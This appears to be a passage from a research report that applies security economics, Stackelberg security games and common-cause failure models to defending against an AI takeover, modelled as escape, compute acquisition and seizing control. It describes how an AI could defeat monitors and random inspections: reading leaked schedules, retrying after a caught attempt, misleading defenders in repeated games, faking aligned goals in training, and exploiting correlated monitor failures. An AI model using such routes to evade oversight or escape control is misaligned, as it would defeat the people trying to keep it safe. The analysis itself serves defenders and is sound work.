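*CBDRA-IS* (Aleiadeh and Abdallah, 2026) compared ways of dividing a security budget on 11 larger attack graphs representing real-world systems. Its method ranks the assets by several measures of how central each one is in the network, such as how many links it has or how many of the shortest paths pass through it. It then averages the rankings and uses them to divide the budget. In most cases, this did better than the minimum cut and three other standard methods, including defence in depth, which protects a system with several layers.

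The test does not contradict the proof. No ranking can beat the minimum cut when all the proof's assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in the cases where the minimum cut lost. The proof concerns a single target and an attacker on a single path, whereas the framework also covered attacks on several systems at once and failures that spread from one asset to another. Real networks also tend to have some links that are much easier to attack than others, which a method that only counts links ignores.

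Takeover trees drawn by experts would probably be just as uneven. The number of routes is therefore a good first guess about where to spend, but a defender with estimates of the starting chances and unit costs should use them. The rankings may not apply to takeover, because an asset can have many connections without being on any route the AI would need.

### Several defenders

AI companies, cloud providers and governments each control part of the defence, but all the advice so far assumes one defender who can move money freely between stages. Suppose that five countries each have their own suppliers of computing power, and that an AI can buy or seize it in any of them, so that stage B has ten routes instead of two. The same 6 units, divided evenly among these routes, leave a takeover probability of e^(−6/10), or 55%, up from 5.0%. Getting back to 5.0% by spending on stage B alone would take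 30 units.

If even one country spends nothing, the money that the other four spend on stage B is wasted, because the AI will go to the fifth. Stage B is also now the widest stage instead of the narrowest. If stage A still has only three routes, the countries should move all 6 units there, which would leave 13.5%. But that means paying to secure an AI developer that may be in another country. If each country also had its own developer from which an AI could escape, stage A would grow to 15 routes.

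In 1983, Hirshleifer described two kinds of public good, which is something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it. With a weakest-link good, the lowest contribution determines how much everyone gets. His example was an island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast, so the lowest section determines whether the island floods. With a best-shot good, only the highest contribution counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

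Defending alternative routes is a weakest-link good, because protection depends on the least defended route. Defending required stages is a best-shot good if defences are all or nothing, because closing one stage protects everyone. If spending instead lowers the chance of passing a stage gradually, as under e^(−x), and the stages are equally wide, protection depends only on total spending across the stages, however it is divided.

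The economist Hal Varian studied free riding in all three cases. When protection depends on total spending, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs pays for everything, and the others contribute nothing. Suppose that takeover depends on a single route that five countries can all pay to protect, and that each would lose 20 units from a takeover (an unrealistically small figure that keeps the arithmetic simple). A country deciding for itself stops paying once the probability of takeover has fallen to 5%, because more protection would then cost it more than it saves. The five together would lose 100 units, so if they acted jointly, it would be worth paying until the probability was 1%. Reaching 1% takes 4.6 units in total, compared with 3.0 to reach 5%, but no country has a reason to pay the extra 1.6 by itself.

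When overall protection depends on the weakest defence, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Suppose five countries each guard one route, and one of them would lose only 2 units from a takeover. That country stops investing once its defence has a 50% chance of holding. The other four gain nothing by doing more at home, but they can pay to improve the fifth country's defences, and they might find this well worth the money.

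Abdallah and colleagues measured how bad such divided decisions can get. In their example, an attacker must take a chain of assets in order, each asset has a different owner, and the first is by far the most valuable. Everyone would be safest if all the money went on the first link, because every attack has to cross it. But each owner is just as well off guarding the link to its own asset, so it is a stable outcome for all of them to do that. With six owners who have 1 unit each, the attacker then has a 37% chance of taking the first asset, compared with 0.25% if all six units went on the first link. They proved that, with a total budget of B units, divided and biased decisions can make the expected loss up to e^B times as high as it needs to be, which is about 400 times for 6 units.

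In another of their examples, one defender's bias helps its neighbour. The first defender has a budget of 5 units, and the second has 20 and owns an asset further along the attacker's path. If both judge probabilities correctly, the second defender spends everything on the last link, which does nothing for the first, and their total expected loss is 16.42. If the second defender is biased, it also spends on the earlier links, and the total loss falls to 1.13, because those links protect both assets and the first defender could not afford to guard them well. A rich defender who understood this could fund its poorer neighbour on purpose.

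## Defending against an attacker who observes the defences

In the budget models so far, the defender buys its defences once and keeps them in place, so the attacker can study them and take the best remaining route. If the defences can move, as a team of inspectors can, the defender can choose their positions at random each day, so that the attacker has to guess where they will be.

### Defences that stay in place

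The fixed version of the problem is called network interdiction. One side removes links from a network, and the other makes the best use of what remains. The two sides take turns, and each can see what the other has done. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, applied models of this kind to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity grid.

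Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) explain in *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures* that the order of moves in a model depends on its purpose. An attacker-defender model finds the worst an attacker could do to a system, while a defender-attacker model helps plan defences in advance. Attack-defence trees are usually defender-attacker models, because the defender buys its countermeasures first. A defender-attacker-defender model adds the defender's response to the attack. In a takeover, that response might be to shut down the data centres an AI was using, which helps only if people notice the attack in time.

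Fixed defences tend to be worth buying only as a complete set. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, describe a model by Dziubiński and Goyal in which an attack always destroys an undefended point but never a defended one. The defender protects either the smallest set of points that keeps the network connected or nothing. In a takeover tree, this would mean buying a whole blocking set or saving the money. Smaller purchases made sense in the earlier budget examples only because they raised the attacker's costs.

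### Random defences

Suppose the defender of the takeover tree has 7 units, which is enough to block any two of stage A's three routes but not to close the stage. If the defences were fixed, some attack would always work. If the blocks are easy to move, the defender could choose which two routes to block at random each day, so that each route is open one day in three on average. An AI that knew this rule but not the day's choice would fail two times out of three, whichever route it tried.

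A Stackelberg security game is a general model of this situation. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied competition between two firms in which one commits first and the other responds. In the security version, the defender is the leader and commits first, with too few teams to guard every target. The attacker is the follower and responds by picking one target from a list.

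The defender chooses a coverage probability for each target, which is how often a team will be there. The attacker learns these probabilities, perhaps by watching for a few weeks, but does not know where the teams are on the day it attacks. If c is the coverage probability of a target, an attack there is worth:

c × (attacker's payoff if a team is there) + (1 − c) × (attacker's payoff if no team is there)

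The attacker's best response is to attack the target that gives it the highest expected payoff. The defender's expected payoff has the same form, and the defender chooses the coverage that maximises it, given the attacker's response.

In *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) use rock, paper, scissors to show why the commitment has to be random. A player who announces "rock" in advance will lose, but announcing that each move is equally likely gives the opponent nothing to exploit. More generally, being able to commit to a random strategy never leaves the leader worse off in equilibrium.

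### Making the attacker indifferent

Suppose one inspection team has to cover four routes, which are worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 to an attacker who gets through and nothing to one who is caught. If the team always guards the most valuable route, the attacker takes the next one and gets 8. Guarding all four equally often is only slightly better, because the attacker will try the most valuable route and get through three times out of four, for an expected payoff of 7.5.

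The ORIGAMI algorithm, by Kiekintveld and colleagues, does much better. It starts with the most valuable route and adds coverage until that route is worth no more to the attacker than the next one. It then adds coverage to both until they are worth no more than the third, and continues until the team has no time left:

| Step | Coverage of the routes worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 | Team's time used | Attacker's best expected payoff |
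|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bring the top route down to 8 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Bring the top two down to 5 | 0.50, 0.38, 0, 0 | 0.88 | 5 |
| Divide the remaining time | 0.53, 0.41, 0.06, 0 | 1 | 4.7 |

In the last step, the algorithm divides the remaining time so that the three routes stay equally attractive. If k is their common value, the coverage of a route worth v is 1 − k/v. The three coverages must add up to 1, so:

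k = 2 / (1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5) = 4.7

The team never visits the fourth route, because an attack there is worth only 2 to the attacker even if it is certain to succeed. Moving any coverage there from the other three routes would raise the value of attacking at least one of them above 4.7.

The attacker now has three equally good choices, and the defender may care which one it takes. Suppose the defender would lose 6, 10 and 8 respectively if the attacker succeeded on these routes. Its expected loss is 2.8 if the attacker tries the most valuable route, but 7.5 if it tries the third. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender can usually bring this about by moving a little coverage from the most valuable route to the other two, which makes the attacker strictly prefer the most valuable route.

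In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so when the attacker has several equally good responses, the defender's payoff is the same whichever one the attacker picks. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) relies on this in a game where the defender chooses a "safe set" for a system and the attacker responds. The value of that game doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties. A takeover is close to zero-sum if the AI wants it and people want to prevent it.

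### Routes that all lead to takeover

Unlike the four routes in the example, which have different prizes, the routes through a stage of a takeover all lead to the same prize. If they are equally likely to work, the defender should cover them equally often, so one team covers each route 1/w of the time in a stage of width w. The AI then gets through stage B half the time, stage A two-thirds of the time and stage C three-quarters of the time, so narrow stages are again the best to defend.

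If the team divides its time among the stages, spending a share a on stage A, b on stage B and c on stage C, its chance of catching an attack is a/3 + b/2 + c/4. This is highest, at one half, when the team spends all its time on stage B. The attacker can guarantee even odds by choosing at random between A1–B1–C1 and A2–B2–C2, since the team can be on only one of these paths. One team can therefore do no better than one half, and a second team at stage B would raise the chance of stopping the attack to 100%. This matches the earlier minimum-cut result without assuming how fast returns diminish, but it does assume that a team never misses an attack on the route it is watching.

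Police checkpoints in a city pose the same problem on a larger scale. In *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, an attacker drives from a starting point to a target and fails if the route passes a checkpoint. The number of possible plans grows very quickly. *Physical security to cybersecurity* (2015) gives the example of 20 junctions with a road between every pair. There are almost 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints, and the attacker has about 10^18 paths to choose from.

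Researchers solve such games without listing all the plans. Their method starts with a few plans for each side and finds the best random mixture of them. It then adds each side's best reply to the other's mixture and repeats until no reply improves either side's result. The answer is exact, unlike that of the evolutionary arms race between attack and defence plans. An early version, given ten hours, could place only four checkpoints in a network of 250 junctions. A later one placed 10–15 checkpoints in the whole road network of Mumbai, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets.

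### When neither side sees the other's move

An attacker may have to act before it knows how the defender allocates its resources. Kovenock and Roberson study this case, with both sides choosing at the same time. The defender wants to keep a network connected, and the attacker wants to break it up. Whichever side commits more effort to a point in the network wins that point. The attacker needs to win every point in at least one minimal cut set, so the defender needs to win at least one point in every such set.

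The network belongs to the defender, so a minimal cut set here is a minimal attack, and each point in the network is a leaf of the takeover tree. Kovenock and Roberson's main results assume that no two minimal attacks share a leaf. A takeover tree has this form if it consists of several separate plans under an OR gate. In every equilibrium, the attacker tries at most one plan, which it picks at random. When the defender acts at all, it defends one randomly chosen step in each plan, and those steps form a blocking set.

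In the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, the defender's efforts against the different plans rise and fall together, so attempting a second plan would take the attacker more effort without improving its chances. The defender also gains nothing by guarding a second step in the same plan.

For example, suppose there are three separate plans, with one, two and three steps. The attacker chooses each plan with a probability proportional to one divided by its number of steps, which gives 55%, 27% and 18%. How often it attacks depends on the stakes:

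defender's relative strength = (value of safety to the defender) / (value of success to the attacker × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3))

If safety is worth ten times as much to the defender as success is to the attacker, the relative strength is 5.5. The defender always protects all three plans, and the attacker stays away 82% of the time because attacking is rarely worth the effort. If the attacker's effort cost a tenth as much, the relative strength would fall to 0.55. The attacker would always attack, and the defender would give up 45% of the time because defending cost too much. An AI that could run many copies of itself cheaply might cause this change.

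The takeover tree used throughout has 24 minimal attacks that share nine leaves, so these results don't carry over directly. Kovenock and Roberson solve some networks with overlapping cut sets, but they warn that the outcome may depend critically on the details of the network.

The prediction of a single attack also depends on the greater effort always winning. Clark and Konrad studied a contest in which each side's chance of winning a point is proportional to its share of the effort there, and the attacker needs to win only one point. They found that the attacker should attack every point at once. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both kinds of contest on people. When the greater effort always won, attackers chose a single point more than 80% of the time, as predicted. When the chance of winning was proportional to effort, they attacked every point less than 30% of the time and still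 chose a single point almost 45% of the time. An AI might follow the theory more closely than these players did, so a defender should not count on facing one attack at a time.

### Patrols in the field

Police and other agencies have used Stackelberg security games since 2007. In *AI for Social Impact*, Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) describe the best-known systems, which they and their collaborators built. The first, ARMOR, scheduled road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport's safety experts supplied the payoffs, which were linked to how many people an attack on each terminal might kill.

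The US Federal Air Marshal Service followed in 2009 with IRIS, which assigns armed marshals to flights. US airlines then flew about 29,000 flights a day, far too many to cover. Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate that there are 17 trillion ways to assign just 10 marshals to 100 flights. Their method avoids listing every assignment by working with the probability that a marshal is aboard each flight. A marshal who flies out also has to fly home, which limits the possible probabilities.

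It is hard to tell whether such systems prevent attacks, because attacks are rare. Controlled experiments are also often impossible once a system is in daily use, according to *Security Applications* (2009). Evaluators have had to rely on indirect evidence. Airport police seized more guns and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and they kept using it for ten years. The US Coast Guard found that the PROTECT system made its harbour patrols less predictable. It also reported more illicit activity in the port, with no additional resources, presumably because the patrols were finding more of it. Mock attackers who watched the patrols before and after the change judged the new ones a stronger deterrent.

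Fare dodging on the Los Angeles Metro is common enough that patrol schedules can be compared by counting captures. In a trial over 21 weekdays, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Security Games in the Field*, gave a team of two officers either a game-theoretic schedule or a random one that the officers could adjust using their own knowledge. The game-theoretic schedules averaged 15.5 captures per 30 minutes, compared with 9.6 for the random ones. This is good evidence that the game-theoretic method beats simple randomising, though it was tested only against fare dodgers.

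Delle Fave and colleagues also ran a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers at ten stations. Observers rated security higher under the game-theoretic schedules than under the human planners' schedules on 11 of 12 questions. But the officers followed the human planners' schedules first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The exercise had no attackers to catch, so it measured only how secure the stations seemed.

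Wildlife rangers have much more data, because poachers leave snares behind. The PAWS system predicts where poachers will go and uses the predictions to plan patrols. In an eight-month test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas that PAWS rated high-threat as in areas it rated low-threat. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports further trials in Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park, and in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. The rangers in the Ugandan trials were not told the ratings. The table shows three of the four trials, with the last column calculated from the published distances.

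| Trial | Predicted risk | Squares with signs of poaching | Such squares per 100 km walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, late 2017 | High | 6 of 18 | 8.4 |
| | Low | 2 of 10 | 15.9 |
| Murchison Falls, early 2018 | High | 17 of 36 | 8.6 |
| | Low | 1 of 13 | 2.2 |
| Srepok, winter 2018–19 | High | 14 of 42 | 13.5 |
| | Low | 0 of 36 | 0 |

The predictions did well overall, but the first trial looks worse when measured by distance walked, because rangers walked much further in each high-risk square. That trial's low-risk figure also rests on only two finds. More importantly for takeover, the trials tested whether PAWS could predict where poachers already went, not what clever poachers would do after studying the new patrols.

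### What changes with a superhuman attacker

Human attackers often fail to choose the best target. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) describes models in which the attacker is more likely to pick a target the more attractive it looks and the less coverage it has. In *PROTECT*, Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) found through experiments that a model of this kind handled real-world uncertainty better than one that assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

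It seems wiser to assume that a superhuman AI will choose its best response, because a defence that relies on the attacker's mistakes could fail badly if the attacker made none. The coverage in the four-route example limits even a perfect attacker to an expected 4.7. A superhuman attacker can do better only by violating the game's assumptions, several of which look fragile.

Randomising assumes that the attacker cannot see where the team is today. If the AI can read the schedule in the four-route example, it takes the route worth 10 whenever the team is elsewhere and the route worth 8 otherwise, for an average of 8.9. Always guarding the top route would hold the AI to 8, so randomising with a leaked schedule is worse for the defender than not randomising. In Los Angeles, transit officers received their schedules on smartphones, which updated the plan when an arrest or emergency made them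 miss a train. A developer guarding against its own AI might do better to generate the schedule with dice and keep it on paper, since the AI might be able to read a digital one.

Even a partial leak can help the attacker a lot. Suppose two teams cover four equally valuable routes, so that each route has a team half the time and an AI with no leaked information has a 50% chance of getting through. If the teams always cover either routes 1 and 2 or routes 3 and 4, an AI that can see route 1 knows where both teams are and always gets through. If the defender instead chooses among all six possible pairs, seeing route 1 gives the AI an 83% chance. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) points out that traditional algorithms ignore such correlations between targets because they optimize only how often each target has a team. The paper's optimal algorithm accounts for them, and took about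 three minutes on average for simulated games with 20 targets and 10 teams.

A developer could use decoys to exploit the AI's uncertainty. *Physical security to cybersecurity* describes a game in which the defender adds honeypots, which are fake computers that lure an attacker and reveal what it is doing. If a developer added three fake escape routes to the three real ones in stage A, an AI that could not tell them apart would choose a fake one half the time, but the decoys would not hinder an AI that could.

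Deterrence is also doubtful, since it depends partly on the penalty for getting caught. Sinha and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, where a successful attack is worth 1, 2, 4 or 10 to the attacker and the penalty for getting caught is 1, 4, 4 or 5. With the best coverage, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.67, the attacker expects to gain nothing from any target. Without those penalties, the best coverage would leave it an expected gain of about 1.2.

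An AI that expects its developer to retrain or replace it anyway may think it has little to lose. If an attacker would gain V by succeeding and lose L by getting caught, an attack stops being worthwhile once coverage reaches V/(V + L). With one team at stage B, coverage is one half, so deterring the AI would require getting caught to be as bad for it as taking over would be good. If the AI would gain 200 times as much from taking over as it would lose from getting caught, coverage would need to be 99.5%.

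The basic game also gives the attacker a single attempt. This assumption is reasonable for a suicide bomber, but an AI may be able to try again if people mistake its first attempt for a malfunction or if other copies of it are still running. With coverage of one half, an AI that gets three independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Random inspections therefore protect a stage only if catching one attempt leads people to stop the others.

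Many repeated games favour the defender, because it can learn what the attacker wants. Sinha and colleagues describe a method that tries different coverages against a rational attacker with unknown payoffs and is guaranteed to find the best one in a manageable number of rounds. In wildlife protection, poachers kill some animals in each round, but a defender against AI takeover must not lose even one round. An AI that knew it was in such a game might also mislead the defender in the early rounds.

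The defender may also be wrong about the payoffs. This matters less for takeover than for airports in one respect, because every route leads to the same prize, but the routes may differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose that, with no team present, buying computing power (B1) would succeed 90% of the time and seizing it (B2) only 30%. The best plan is to watch B1 three-quarters of the time and B2 the rest, which leaves the AI a 22.5% chance of succeeding at stage B. A defender who thought the routes equally promising would split the team's time evenly and leave a 45% chance. A defender who confused the two success rates would watch B1 only a quarter of the time and leave a 67.5% chance.

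*Physical security to cybersecurity* describes algorithms that replace each exact payoff with a range and look for the coverage that does best in the worst case. If the defender in this example knew only that each route would work between 30% and 90% of the time, the cautious choice would be to split the team's time evenly, which guarantees that the AI's chance at stage B is at most 45%. However, a route missing from the list has no payoff range, and a random schedule will never send a team there.

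## Defences that fail together and stages that can be skipped

The budget calculations so far have multiplied the attacker's chances at the three stages. This is correct only if the outcomes are independent and a takeover needs all three stages. If either assumption is wrong, the defender should divide its money differently.

### Common-cause failure

Suppose two layers of defence each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. But two monitoring programs on the same server will both stop when the server does, which is a common-cause failure.

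The beta-factor model, which engineers have used since the 1970s, describes the problem with one number. Beta (β) is the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a cause that defeats both layers. If each layer fails with probability q:

probability that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures are shared, the result is 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181, or 1.8%.

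Adding more layers barely helps if they fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares ten layers that fail independently with ten that always fail together. The table adds an intermediate case.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | No shared failures | A tenth shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
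| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 10% |

The better the layers, the larger the relative error from assuming they fail independently. If each of two layers fails only 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail 0.108% of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01% that independence would give. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws the same lesson from the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator: when separate failures are rare, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

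The textbook *Risk Assessment* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses the beta-factor model. This model assumes that a shared cause always disables every component in a group, so it can be too pessimistic about large groups. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts of US nuclear plants mostly use two more detailed models, the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models. These can distinguish a cause that disables two of four pumps from one that disables all four.

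### How often layers fail together

Some of the clearest measurements of defences failing together come from computer security. Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, analysed tests of 37 security products against up to 1,711 exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw). For each of 606 pairs of products, he compared the share of exploits that both missed with the share expected if their failures were independent. The expected share was too low for 91% of the pairs, by a factor of 6.1 on average. The last column below shows the beta-factor model fitted to his averages.

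| Products | One product misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 antivirus-type programs, 2012 | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% | 42% |
| 16 intrusion prevention systems, 2012 | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% | 10% |
| 8 firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% | 4% |
| 9 firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% | 19% |

The products are long out of date, and the antivirus test used only 43 exploits. Still, assuming that a tenth of failures are shared looks moderate. Frei attributes the shared failures to vendors relying on the same sources of threat information, which leaves them with the same gaps.

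An adaptive attacker would do much better than these averages. Eight exploits got past all nine of the 2013 firewalls, although the independence model predicted that none would get past more than three. An attacker who knew one of those eight could always get through any combination of the nine. Only 19 of the 606 pairs blocked every exploit.

AI developers may face the same problem if they use AI models to monitor other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When a model graded less accurate models, it overrated them because it marked their wrong answers as correct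 whenever it shared their mistakes.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. None of this measures how often two monitors would miss the same escape attempt, so it can't be used to set β for a takeover tree. It does make a β of zero implausible, although the bowtie study of losing control over AI assumed zero by treating its barriers as independent.

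### One ability that opens several stages

In a takeover tree, the shared cause may be one of the attacker's skills. A very persuasive AI might get people to let it out (A3), find someone to rent computing power for it (B1) and manipulate politics (C2). These are three separate actions, unlike the single act P in the earlier example, but the same skill makes all of them easier.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI is extraordinarily persuasive. If it is, it has a 55% chance of passing each of three stages, and otherwise it has a 5% chance. Its average chance at each stage is 10%, so a defender who multiplied the three averages would put the probability of takeover at 0.1%. The correct figure is 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³, or 1.7%.

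Dependence of this kind also changes what the defender should buy. In the exponential model, spending y units on a stage of width w lowers the attacker's chance there to e^(−y/w). Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI can talk its way through all three stages regardless of that spending. With 6 units on stage B, the probability of takeover is 0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−3), or 9.7%. Doubling the budget lowers it only to 5.2%, and moving money between the stages cannot lower it below 5%.

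Suppose that 1 unit would buy a defence that does not depend on anyone's judgement, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a building, and that this would halve the 5% chance. Buying it would raise the risk to 10.5% for a defender with 6 units but lower it to 2.9% for a defender with 12. It becomes worth buying at a budget of about 6.5 units, so a defender should start with the ordinary weaknesses and add variety once those are under control.

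Adding a weaker monitor can stop more attacks than adding a stronger one, if the weaker one's misses overlap less with those of the existing monitor. Suppose a developer has one monitor that misses 10% of attacks and wants to add another. The stronger candidate misses 5% of attacks, but the first monitor also misses three-fifths of those, so together they miss 3%. The weaker candidate misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the first monitor's, so together they miss 2%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* lists ways to make layers fail for different reasons, such as measuring different physical quantities or using different power sources.

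Choosing AI models from different companies may not be enough to stop them failing together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide to which models fail differently. They compared the patterns in text written by 38 models by compressing it, since texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together. They also scored how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on unrelated tests, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The score was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Differences in what the texts meant were barely related to shared errors.

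Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and judged which of seven general conditions could make each one fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but five of the conditions could make all three fail. For example, all three could fail if an AI learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals.

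A more promising pair is debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model represents concepts internally. Each could work under conditions that might defeat the other, except when safety training carries over badly to new situations, a problem that threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than tests. They conclude that researchers should often prioritise techniques with unusual weaknesses over more reliable ones that fail when the others do.

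### When a required stage can be skipped

If an ability opens only one stage, that stage no longer protects anything, however much the defender has spent on it. The result is the same if the analyst wrongly marked the stage as required. Stage B would be unnecessary, for instance, if an AI could take over using only the computers it already runs on.

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that stage B can be skipped. The defender has 6 units and spends a on stage A and b on stage B. (Stage C gets nothing, because it is wider than stage A and no less open to doubt.) The probability of takeover becomes:

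e^(−a/3) × (0.9 × e^(−b/2) + 0.1)

If the defender puts everything on stage B, the risk is 0.9 × 0.050 + 0.1, or 14.5%, nearly three times the 5.0% it would expect if it trusted the tree. If it puts everything on stage A, the doubt about B makes no difference and the risk is e^(−2), or 13.5%. If it puts 3 units on each, the risk is 0.368 × (0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1), or 11.1%.

To find where all-on-A overtakes all-on-B, call the chance of skipping s and set the two risks equal:

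(1 − s) × e^(−3) + s = e^(−2)

This gives s = (0.1353 − 0.0498) / (1 − 0.0498), or 9.0%. The defender should start hedging well before that. Minimizing the risk by calculus gives the best amount to spend on B:

b = 2 × ln((1 − s) / 2s)

When the chance of skipping, s, is 10%, b is 3.0, so the even split is best. The defender should put everything on B only if s is below 2.4%, and everything on A only if s is above a third.

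| Chance that B can be skipped | All on B | All on A | 3 on each | Best split (A, B) | Risk with best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 13.5% | 8.2% | 0, 6 | 5.0% |
| 5% | 9.7% | 13.5% | 9.6% | 1.5, 4.5 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 11.1% | 3, 3 | 11.1% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 13.9% | 4.6, 1.4 | 12.9% |

The formula for b does not include the size of the budget, so a defender with 12 units and the same 10% doubt should still spend 3 on stage B and the other 9 on stage A. Spending on B helps only if B is required. After 3 units, a third of the AI's remaining chance of getting past B comes from skipping it, which more spending on B cannot prevent.

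An unlisted, undefended route through stage B affects the calculation in the same way as a chance of skipping B. Repeated attempts instead favour putting the whole budget on B. If the AI had three independent attempts, that would leave a 22.8% risk, compared with 27.9% for the even split. This is because an AI that can skip the only defended stage needs just one attempt, so extra attempts don't make it more likely to succeed.

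### Choosing without a reliable probability

The best split depends on s, and nobody has a good way to measure s. Robust methods find an allocation that does tolerably well across a range of possibilities. The simplest minimizes the worst-case risk. If the defender does not estimate the probability of skipping, the worst case is that B can certainly be skipped, so this method puts the whole budget on stage A. That is very cautious, because it ignores how likely it is that B is required.

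Minimax regret is less extreme. *Optimizing Sensor Allocation against Attackers with Uncertain Intentions* (2023) applies it to a defender who does not know which type of attacker it faces. For each type, regret is the gap between the defender's result and the one it could have had by preparing for that type alone. The defender chooses the allocation whose largest regret is smallest. For the takeover tree, the best achievable risk is 5.0% if B is required and 13.5% if B can be skipped.

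| Spending | Risk if B is required | Risk if B can be skipped | Risk at a 10% chance of skipping | Largest regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on B | 5.0% | 100% | 14.5% | 86.5 |
| 3 on A, 3 on B | 8.2% | 36.8% | 11.1% | 23.3 |
| 2 on each stage | 11.5% | 31.1% | 13.4% | 17.6 |
| 4.9 on A, 1.1 on B | 11.2% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 6.2 |
| 6 on A | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 8.6 |

The minimax-regret choice is 4.9 units on A and 1.1 on B. If the chance of skipping really is 10%, the defender does about one percentage point worse than with the best split. That loss seems acceptable in exchange for protection against a badly wrong estimate.

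Minimax regret depends heavily on which possibilities the defender includes. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes a version in which the defender knows the attacker's payoffs only as ranges. A defender who was confident that s lay between 0 and 20% could treat s as a range too. Spending 2.3 units on A and 3.7 on B would then minimise the maximum regret, and would never be more than 2.3 points worse than the best split. Including the possibility that B can certainly be skipped moves more than 2 units from B to A, so an analyst could steer the result by adding a far-fetched scenario.

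A precise optimum can be fragile in other models too. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022), in *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, found that in games with several defenders, a slight error about what the attacker wants can dramatically change how well the defenders do. Their robust solutions resist such errors and sometimes leave the defenders much better off than the usual solutions do.

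### Defence in depth

Defence in depth is safety engineers' older answer to such doubts. Its layers are meant to keep a system safe even if some of them fail. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it when describing their approaches to AI safety. The psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model is a popular illustration, in which each layer is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

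The picture illustrates common-cause failure well, since slices with holes in the same places are little better than one slice. It fits an intelligent attacker less well, because the holes in an accident line up by chance, while an attacker looks for places where they already line up, as they did for the eight exploits that beat every firewall. The picture also puts every slice in the attacker's way, so it leaves out the possibility of going around one.

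Defence in depth also does not tell the defender how much to spend on each layer. The minimax-regret split in the table does better than putting 2 units on each of the three stages, whether or not stage B can be skipped. The only doubt in that example was whether B could be skipped, so the even split's money on stage C, the widest, was poorly spent.

The case for covering every stage is stronger if the AI might be able to skip any one of them and the defender cannot tell which. The allocation with the lowest worst-case risk then spreads the 6 units evenly over all nine leaves, which holds the risk to 26.4% whichever stage is skipped. Putting everything on one stage would leave a risk of 100% if the AI could skip that stage. But the even spread is a worse choice if each stage is unlikely to be skippable. If each stage independently had a 10% chance of being skippable, spending 2 units on A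 and 4 on B would leave a risk of 12.5%, compared with 17.8% for the even spread.

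## Which stages of an AI takeover have been claimed to be required

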